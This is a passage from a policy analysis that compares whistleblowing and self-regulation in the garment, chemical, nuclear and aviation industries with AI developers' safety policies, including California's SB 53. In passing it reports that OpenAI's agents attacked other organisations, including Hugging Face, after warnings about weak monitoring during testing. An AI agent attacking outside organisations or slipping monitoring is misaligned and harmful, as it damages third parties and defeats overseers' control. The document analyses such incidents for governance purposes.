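| Compliance with the committee law | 0.22 standard deviations better | Improvement persisted |
| Index of safety and awareness | 0.16 standard deviations better | Still better, but the difference could be chance |
| Wages and employment | No detectable harm | No detectable harm |
| Job satisfaction and well-being | Slightly worse | Clearly better only in well-managed factories |

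These are small effects. If factories' safety scores followed a bell curve, a rise of 0.16 standard deviations would move a factory from the middle of the ranking to above about 56 percent of the others.

Boudreau also found that, in the 62 factories with usable records, the share of workers visiting the factory clinic fell by 15 to 16 percent. Official injury registers showed slightly more injuries, most of them minor. The most likely explanation is that fewer workers got hurt and those who did were more willing to report it. Someone who looked only at the registers might have concluded that the committees made factories more dangerous.

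The improvements came mainly in factories that were already well managed, and badly managed ones did not improve. Nobody died in an accident at the 84 factories during the trial, so it can't show whether committees prevent disasters. It also doesn't show what workers could achieve without the buyers, whose threat to leave made managers take the committees seriously.

*Monitoring Workers' Rights* (2017) concluded that committees of workers and managers achieve little where employers or the state control the unions. That doesn't necessarily conflict with Boudreau's result, because her trial admitted a factory only after the buyers had checked that its workers chose their representatives democratically. The buyers often had to arrange a new election first, and many committees elsewhere would not meet that requirement.

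### Why garment workers stayed silent

Garment workers had the best evidence of violations, but they could lose their jobs for using it. Esbenshade found that factories regularly fired union activists despite the codes, and that some workers were killed. Anner (2018) explains in *Labor control regimes and worker resistance in global supply chains* that employers may not need to threaten anyone in countries with few other jobs, such as Bangladesh and Indonesia. Workers there avoid union activity because they expect to lose their jobs and stay unemployed for a long time. Some employers elsewhere used or threatened violence.

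Suppose a factory owes a worker $100 in overtime, and reporting it would give her a 50 percent chance of getting the money. If there is a 20 percent chance that the factory will sack her for reporting it, and losing the job would cost her $400 in wages, her expected gain is $50 and her expected loss is $80. She is better off saying nothing, even though her complaint is true. A union can change this by complaining on behalf of everyone, so that the manager can't solve the problem by sacking one person. The Bangladesh Accord also gave workers a complaint channel outside the factory.

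Many workers had no such help. Of the 19 complaints that the Fair Labor Association investigated, three came from China and none from Vietnam, though by 2010 the two countries had 55 percent of the workers at its members' suppliers. Neither country allowed independent unions. More than half the complaints came from Central America and the Caribbean, where workers had long-standing ties to foreign campaigners. So the workers with the fewest rights were often not the ones who could complain.

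### What AI staff have at stake

The closest equivalent to garment workers at an AI company is its technical staff. They can see that a colleague has skipped an evaluation or that a safeguard doesn't work, when nobody outside has any reason to suspect it. (Data labellers can suffer real harm in their work, but they are unlikely to know whether a developer has kept its safety policy.)

Employees would also be among the victims of the worst AI catastrophes, so AI companies do employ people with a personal interest in safety. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) reports that a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026 described the people building AI as believing that it "could kill us all", and that a senior colleague publicly agreed.

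But a risk that a researcher shares with everyone else gives her only a weak selfish reason to speak up. Suppose her warning would reduce the chance of a catastrophe that kills a million people, including her, by one in 10,000. If she values her own life at $10 million, the added safety is worth $1,000 to her, even though the warning would save 100 lives on average.

An AI company employee who reports a breach could lose a lot of money. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter criticising broad confidentiality agreements. Shares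 also give AI staff a reason to want a model released on time, whereas garment workers seldom owned any part of the factory.

AI staff have a large advantage over garment workers because companies compete to hire them. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave unless he came back, and he returned within days. Few garment workers have ever had that much power over an employer. But OpenAI's staff used it to restore a chief executive, and there is no comparable case in which AI staff forced a company to keep a safety promise. Resigning alone is much less effective, because a researcher who leaves can no longer see what the company does next.

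### Warnings and dismissals in 2026

Months before OpenAI's agents attacked other organisations, two employees warned top executives by email that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives told them the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). OpenAI answered that it was committed to safety and that it acted promptly on reported problems.

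The two employees noticed a weakness early and told people with the power to fix it, as a good internal reporting system needs people to do. OpenAI extended its monitoring of testing and training after the Hugging Face attack, so it seems to have learned a lesson that it could have learned earlier from the emails. Still, the warning might have been hard to judge at the time, since executives at a large AI company probably receive many warnings that come to nothing.

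On 1 October, two days after OpenAI signed the White House Accord, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dismissed three members of its safety team. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

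Each gave a different account of why they were fired. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI told Korbak orally, not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he replied. According to Koch, Balesni said he had lost the company's trust by speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said she still had access from earlier recruiting work, had asked for it to be removed, and had opened the email by accident and reported it within minutes.

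OpenAI said it had found a pattern of misconduct and clear violations of its rules on sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with "safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). A company needs to protect secrets, especially about the security of its models, and may have good reasons not to discuss individual employees in public. But without the details, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI punished misconduct or used the rules to remove inconvenient people. They had the same difficulty when Russell gave a business reason for closing a unionised factory.

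OpenAI's remaining staff may also have to guess whether the company retaliated, and a researcher who thinks there is even a small chance that it did may keep quiet. In a joint letter on 8 October, the three wrote that the company's communications about the dismissals were making colleagues "afraid to speak". They also feared that OpenAI would use the case to end its work with METR, but in November OpenAI included METR among its embedded evaluators. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives had meanwhile asked Altman to protect whistleblowers.

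A court may examine a similar dispute at xAI. Devin Kim, an early engineer there, sued the company and its parent, SpaceX, in June 2026. He alleges that Jimmy Ba, a co-founder and his supervisor, rejected his proposals for safety measures and dismissed him in September 2025, just before he was due to present on AI safety to the company's leaders. *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that neither company immediately responded to requests for comment. By the time Kim sued, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety had named him its president, but a garment worker on an employer's blacklist would be very unlikely to recover so well.

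The fears have since spread beyond a few individuals. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. These sources described many employees who no longer believed that the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees who knew about the models also feared that executives would put profit first.

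OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe and that it may hold back even when doing so hurts the company, citing its delayed training run. Neither reply contradicts the employees' main worry. Because the sources were anonymous, readers can't tell how many people at each company share that worry, or whether the most worried were the most likely to talk. But two dozen sources described the debate, so some AI staff are evidently willing to report a problem, though fear may determine whom they talk to and whether they give their names.

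### What California's law protects

Ordinary whistleblower laws in the United States mainly protect people who report lawbreaking, but an AI company can create a serious danger without breaking any law. California's Senate Bill 53 partly fills this gap.

The law bars a developer from punishing certain employees for reporting a danger, or from making them sign a contract that prevents such a report. An employee who is punished for reporting can sue without waiting for the attorney general. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that the employee can seek damages, a court order and legal fees.

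All employees are protected when they report a violation of Senate Bill 53, but only "covered employees" are protected when they report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines covered employees as those responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models but has no safety duties may therefore have to show that the company broke the act to be protected.

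If a company drops a test from its framework, skipping that test is no longer a violation, and most staff lose the stronger ground for reporting it. The smaller group with safety duties could still report the danger, but they must have reasonable cause to believe that it is "specific and substantial". That may be hard to show for a model whose abilities nobody has properly tested.

The law has other gaps. It applies only to people whose employment contracts come under California law. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* suggests that a good lawyer could argue for including certain contractors, but those contractors can't be sure of protection. The definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out risks from lawful activity by the federal government. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* objects that a loss of control over a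 model counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. The attack on Hugging Face would not have met that condition.

Employees must also choose the right listener. Under the text of section 1107.1 on FindLaw, a covered employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. Journalists, outside evaluators and the public are not on the list. Applied to the cases of 2026, that wording gives rather different results:

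| Who spoke | To whom | Would this section cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Two OpenAI employees worried about monitoring | Executives | Probably, if they had safety duties and good grounds for seeing a serious danger |
| Korbak, by his own account | METR | Probably not, because METR is an outside evaluator |
| Kim, by his own account | Managers at xAI | No, because xAI dismissed him before the law took effect |
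| Employees who spoke to Axios | A journalist | No |

Kim can still rely on older California law, and the others might have claims under other laws. Some limits on disclosure are sensible, since an employee who published a way around a model's safeguards could cause the harm that the safeguards exist to prevent. But adding outside evaluators to the list would create little extra risk, because Anthropic and OpenAI have already trusted them with confidential information.

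California's *SB 53* also requires large developers to give covered employees a way to report dangers anonymously inside the company. Officers and directors receive a summary every quarter, except those whom a report accuses. These summaries would make it harder for a board to claim that it had never heard of a warning like the one in the OpenAI emails. In a small safety team, though, the details of a report may reveal who wrote it.

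### What a report cannot do

Reporting a problem doesn't oblige anyone to fix it. Garment workers could sometimes go further by stopping work. Anner (2018) found that strikes gave workers a much more effective voice than brand-sponsored worker committees did. Low prices and short deadlines left the committees little room to improve anything that cost money or took time. The same deadlines made strikes more powerful, because a stoppage could make a factory miss an urgent order.

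AI developers have urgent deadlines too, so a strike by a few hundred researchers could do them serious harm. But AI staff have no union that regularly bargains over safety policies, and forming one might not be enough. American labour law mainly obliges employers to bargain over pay, hours and working conditions, which probably wouldn't include whether to release a model. Open letters are easier to organise but don't oblige employers to bargain at all. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* notes that the signatories of a 2026 letter on pacing AI development included OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer. Their support may have made the letter more influential, but employees can hardly use a letter to put pressure on managers who have signed it.

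AI staff also mostly lack the power to refuse dangerous work. A garment worker who used her right under the Bangladesh Accord to stay out of an unsafe building was protecting herself directly. Section 1107.1 protects an AI employee who discloses a danger, but it doesn't mention one who refuses to help train the model. If she refuses, the company can give the task to someone else, and the danger to everyone, including her, remains.

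The two industries also differ in what a successful complaint can achieve. An underpaid sewing worker can receive the missing wages, and Russell's workers got their jobs back. An AI researcher who wins a retaliation case can receive damages for losing her job, but the judgment won't necessarily make the company run a test it skipped or withdraw a model. The people the model puts at risk aren't parties to the case. They can't sue under Senate Bill 53 when a company breaks its framework, and before any harm occurs they would have little to show a court under other laws.

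Garment workers could rarely use all of these powers. Collective bargaining, for example, was almost unknown in Bangladesh's garment factories before Rana Plaza. But where a union existed, it could keep raising the same violation for years because its members kept suffering from it. At an AI company, repeated complaints depend on employees, who may leave, sell their shares or change their minds, acting on behalf of people who may never learn that they were in danger.

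## Which other records of self-regulation resemble AI development more closely?

The American chemical and nuclear power industries resemble AI development more closely than the clothing industry does, because their companies adopted safety rules for their own plants and feared rare disasters. Chemical companies that adopted an industry code without penalties cut their pollution no faster than companies outside it. Nuclear operators, however, agreed to strict peer inspections backed by a government regulator, and have had no accident like Three Mile Island since. AI developers' current arrangements are closer to the chemical industry's, so these cases are only mildly encouraging about AI safety policies.

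### What a good comparison needs

In 2023 Holden Karnofsky offered to pay people at least $75 an hour for case studies of standards in other industries. He was most interested in voluntary standards, especially ones that had later shaped regulation, and his high-stakes examples included nuclear plants, chemical producers and airlines. He also wanted cases where inspectors needed creativity or faced a company that resisted them, because he doubted that AI safety would be as easy to check as farm animal welfare. Ideally, the standard would require stronger safeguards when there was stronger evidence of danger, rather than just setting a checklist. He asked for failures as well as successes, such as the credit rating agencies that misjudged how risky some investments were.

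Few records of self-regulation closely resemble AI development. In *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*, Loke started with 20 leads and found only six cases that seemed fairly similar to AI and had enough information to study. The two most successful involved scientists rather than companies. Physicists kept nuclear research from Germany in 1939 and 1940, and biologists agreed on limits to genetic engineering at the Asilomar conference in 1975. Loke spent only an hour or two on each lead, so the ratings are rough, but self-governance seemed more likely where the danger was visible, the field was small and the government appeared ready to intervene.

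### Responsible Care

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The public blamed the whole chemical industry, and between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of it fell from 30 to 14 percent. In 1989 the industry's main American trade association created Responsible Care, a set of codes with more than 100 management practices, and made it a condition of membership.

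The codes resembled today's AI safety policies in leaving the hardest decisions to each company. They required an "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount, so a company could in principle comply with a trivial reduction, such as using less office paper. Companies assessed their own progress every year, and no outsider had to check their assessments. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel persistent offenders but had never done so.

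King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether members had reduced their pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used the toxic emissions reports that American factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency. Their data covered 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Of these firms, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Members owned about a third of the facilities.

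Comparing raw emissions would have been unfair, because members tended to be large. The researchers weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what a typical facility of the same size and type would emit that year, and scored each facility by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

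Members of Responsible Care were dirtier than similar companies when the programme began, and they improved more slowly than non-members. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant in a stricter test that controlled for lasting differences between firms. But that test relied only on firms that joined late or left early, so it had little chance of detecting an effect in either direction. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The safest conclusion is that Responsible Care did not make its members improve faster than other companies.

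The whole industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so without a comparison group the programme would have looked like a success. Lenox attributed the fall mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). AI developers could make the same mistake by crediting their safety policies with every improvement in their models' behaviour.

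Later evidence was worse for the original programme. Between 1988 and 2001, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme, after accounting for differences in the kinds of firms that joined. Over the same period, pollution across all the plants fell by about 4 percent a year.

The industry then added outside verification and a system for disciplining members. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King describes newer research that seems to show the changes helped, because members were more likely to have management systems that reduce toxic waste. King isn't neutral, since he thinks his own study helped bring about the reforms. But an improvement after these changes is what one would expect if the lack of checks and penalties had been a large part of the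 problem.

King and Lenox's study of Responsible Care measured emissions, a continuing harm, because accidents were too rare for the researchers to learn much from them. It therefore can't show whether the program made another Bhopal less likely, which is the question most like the one about AI. The study could compare members with non-members only because the law required both to report their emissions. Nobody could yet repeat it on AI developers, because no comparable public record exists of skipped evaluations or failed safeguards.

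### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission recommended that the industry set and police its own standards, above those the law required. The utilities responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sent teams to evaluate each plant about every 17 months, according to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. INPO had no legal authority over the utilities and relied on pressure from other members. That pressure was strong because every operator expected to suffer if one of them had an accident. Germany's response to the Fukushima accident in Japan later fit that expectation, as it closed all its own reactors.

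Insurance added financial pressure. INPO gave its reports to a utility-sponsored insurer that covered plant damage and the cost of replacement power. According to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), insurers still refer to INPO's practices when deciding whether to cover a reactor and at what price. The blogger Jack Devanney argues that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. He also points to the Price-Anderson Act, under which operators share the cost of a very large accident, so each has a direct interest in how the others run their plants. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) covers several researchers who have looked to nuclear regulation for lessons about AI, and nuclear liability rules are one possible model for catastrophic AI accidents.

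INPO had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses every plant and can fine or close it. From 1990 the NRC required its resident inspectors to read each INPO report and check that the utility had reported any serious problem. They could not use the report as grounds for punishment. But King and Lenox recount that INPO had twice shown the NRC its own assessment, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown after one of the inspections that followed.

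The public could not read INPO's reports. INPO argued that publicity would make staff less frank and encourage utilities to aim for the legal minimum. The secrecy also kept some warnings from the public, because the NRC sometimes decided not to publish ones that INPO had already sent to the industry. GAO counted about 12 such cases in two years and recommended that the NRC publish its warnings anyway. Even so, government inspectors at nuclear plants had read INPO's reports, which gave the arrangement one clear advantage over METR's redacted report on Anthropic.

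### What the nuclear record can prove

Since 1979 American reactors have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years (about 100 reactors for some 45 years) without another accident of that kind. The highest yearly risk per reactor that this record can't rule out comes from the same calculation as for AI developers:

(1 − p)^4,500 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.07%.

This is much better evidence than 36 developer-years without an AI catastrophe. But with 100 reactors, it would still be consistent with about a 6 percent chance of an accident somewhere in the country each year.

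The record also can't show how much credit INPO deserves, because the NRC was inspecting the same plants throughout and operators were gaining experience. In the chemical industry, members could be compared with non-members, but every American nuclear utility belongs to INPO. A programme that everyone joins is much harder to evaluate, although universal membership may also make it more effective.

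Researchers can learn more from events that happen often. Camacho reports that a 1998 study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. INPO estimates that recovering from an emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, so operators had a financial reason to follow its advice. AI companies would have the same kind of reason to adopt safeguards that also make models more reliable for customers, but not to delay a model for a long time.

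Peer inspection can also give a regulator an excuse to do less. In 1982 the NRC cut back one type of inspection because INPO was doing something similar. A few years later, a series of equipment failures and operator errors disabled the feedwater system at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The NRC had carried out one of its remaining inspections of that type at the plant in 1984, but the inspectors missed the danger because they concentrated on management rather than equipment. Two sets of inspectors with the same method can easily miss the same fault, though this case doesn't show that more such inspections would have helped.

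The Nuclear Regulatory Commission again plans fewer inspections, and its chair has justified this partly by the industry's strong safety culture. By April 2026, only one of the nine companies in a government programme for new reactors had joined the supplier programme run by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Some of the others were considering it, and one adviser said it was too early to commit to a system built for large reactors. Companies that had never run a plant had less experience of INPO's benefits. This is discouraging for AI, where a new developer could become dangerous much faster than a startup can build a reactor.

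### Why pilots report their own mistakes

NASA (2021) explains that in October 1974 a United Airlines crew had a dangerous approach and told their company, but had no way to warn other airlines. That December, TWA Flight 514 crashed in similar circumstances, killing everyone on board. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses pilots, began a reporting programme the following spring. In 1976 it handed the reports to NASA, which had no power to punish anyone.

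Under the resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System, a pilot, mechanic or air traffic controller who sees a danger or makes a mistake sends NASA a report. Two analysts screen it within five working days and may phone the reporter with questions. NASA then returns the part of the form with the reporter's name, as proof of reporting, and destroys the original. The account goes into a public database without identifying details. If the danger is urgent, NASA alerts whoever can fix it but can't order them to act.

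Staff have two good reasons to use the system. The first is secrecy: its director said in 2012 that it had never broken a reporter's confidentiality in a million reports, according to NBAA (2012), a business aviation association. The other is protection from punishment. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend the licence if, as NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* sets out:

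- the violation was accidental;
- it involved no crime, no accident and no sign that the pilot was unfit to fly;
- the pilot had no other violation in the previous five years;
- the pilot sent the report within ten days.

The system received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023. More reports don't necessarily mean more danger, since people may have become more willing to send them. By the end of 2023, NASA had received 2,068,784 reports and issued 7,436 alerts, roughly one for every 280 reports. The reports also led to the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation during critical parts of a flight.

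Many airlines now run similar programmes of their own. The FAA's *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs* counts 767 of them at 262 operators, usually with a union or other third party involved. Staff can turn to a union if a manager misuses a report, an option AI researchers generally lack.

A similar system could help AI developers learn from near misses. An engineer who accidentally left a test environment connected to the internet could report it without ending her career, and other companies could check for the same mistake. But the system would be much less useful against deliberate breaches. Under rules like the FAA's, a manager who knowingly skipped an evaluation to release a model on time would not qualify for immunity. NASA (2017) describes its system as neither a whistleblowing channel nor a means of enforcement.

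AI staff also face a different threat from pilots. The FAA can promise not to suspend a pilot's licence, but an AI researcher has no licence and mainly fears dismissal. Pilots also have a stronger personal reason to report danger than most AI researchers do, because they share it with their passengers on every flight.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry group, signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about weaknesses, threats and dangerous abilities, according to the group's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. Six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, took part in the trial. The group reports that the sharing has already led to safety improvements. It prefers voluntary channels for near misses because, it argues, companies share less when they fear penalties. Voluntary reporting in aviation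 gives that argument some support. But pilots can report without their employer's permission and anyone can read the database of reports, whereas the AI companies decide what to share and mostly share it with one another.

### How the industries compare

| | Clothing | Chemicals, before the reforms | Nuclear power | Aviation | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the rules bind | Other companies' factories | The association's members | The operators themselves | Airlines and their staff | The developer itself |
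| Who can penalise a breach | Brands, by moving orders | The association, which expelled nobody | A regulator that can close plants; insurers | A regulator that can suspend licences | Some governments, often with small fines |
| Who can see a breach | Auditors on short visits | Anyone for reported emissions, few for management | Peers and resident inspectors | Airlines, the regulator and staff who report | Mostly the company and a few evaluators |
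| When the harm comes | Mostly now | Pollution now, accidents later | Mostly later | Mostly later, with frequent near misses | Mostly later, with some incidents now |
| Whether one firm's compliance is enough | Yes, for its workers | Yes, for its neighbours | Mostly, for its neighbours | Mostly, for its passengers | Only partly |
| Who can report a breach | Workers who suffer it | Workers and neighbours | Plant staff, who share the risk | Crews, who share the risk | Staff, but few of the people at risk |

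Nuclear power appears to be the closest match, since its companies set themselves rules to prevent a rare, severe harm that the public could not easily foresee. But it had three advantages that AI lacks. The first was a regulator that issued licences. An American nuclear operator needs a licence to run a reactor, whereas an AI developer can generally train a model without one.

Reactor technology was also more settled than AI is. Inspectors could return 17 months later to much the same reactor, but an AI developer may have replaced its best model several times by then. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) adds that experts disagree more about what to measure in an AI model than about whether an aircraft is fit to fly. Even honest peer inspectors of AI developers would therefore agree on less.

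The third advantage was that regulation limited competition between nuclear operators, so a utility lost almost nothing by teaching another how to avoid a shutdown. An AI developer that shared its training methods to improve safety could lose its lead. A scandal at one developer might even send customers to its rivals, although a large enough disaster would probably hurt all developers.

The chemical industry is a closer comparison on competition and on companies' freedom to set their own targets. It is a poor comparison on the number of companies. A poor performer could hide among more than 100 members, whereas campaigners and regulators can watch the handful of companies building the most advanced AI much more closely. Having so few companies should also make agreement easier, as Loke's cases suggest, though one company's refusal matters more when its models are among the best. Aviation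 is the weakest comparison for the policies as a whole, but it may be the most useful for finding a single practice that AI companies could copy.

In the Oxford study *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) drew eight lessons for AI from aviation and nuclear power. They concluded that voluntary initiatives can play an important part in AI safety by using the companies' own expertise, and they made five recommendations for industry groups and two for regulators. The conclusion seems reasonable, but they chose industries where industry groups had been key to improving safety. Someone who studied only Responsible Care before its reforms would have reached a much gloomier conclusion, so Karnofsky was right to ask for failures too.

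In both of the industries that Simpson and colleagues studied, the voluntary programme added to an existing government licensing system. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the co-chairman of the presidential commission similarly said that any oil industry body modelled on INPO would have to come on top of strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). AI developers wrote their policies first, and governments are now adding laws. That order can work too. After Asilomar, the American government made the scientists' recommendations a condition of its research funding, so a laboratory that depended on the money could no longer drop them when they became inconvenient.
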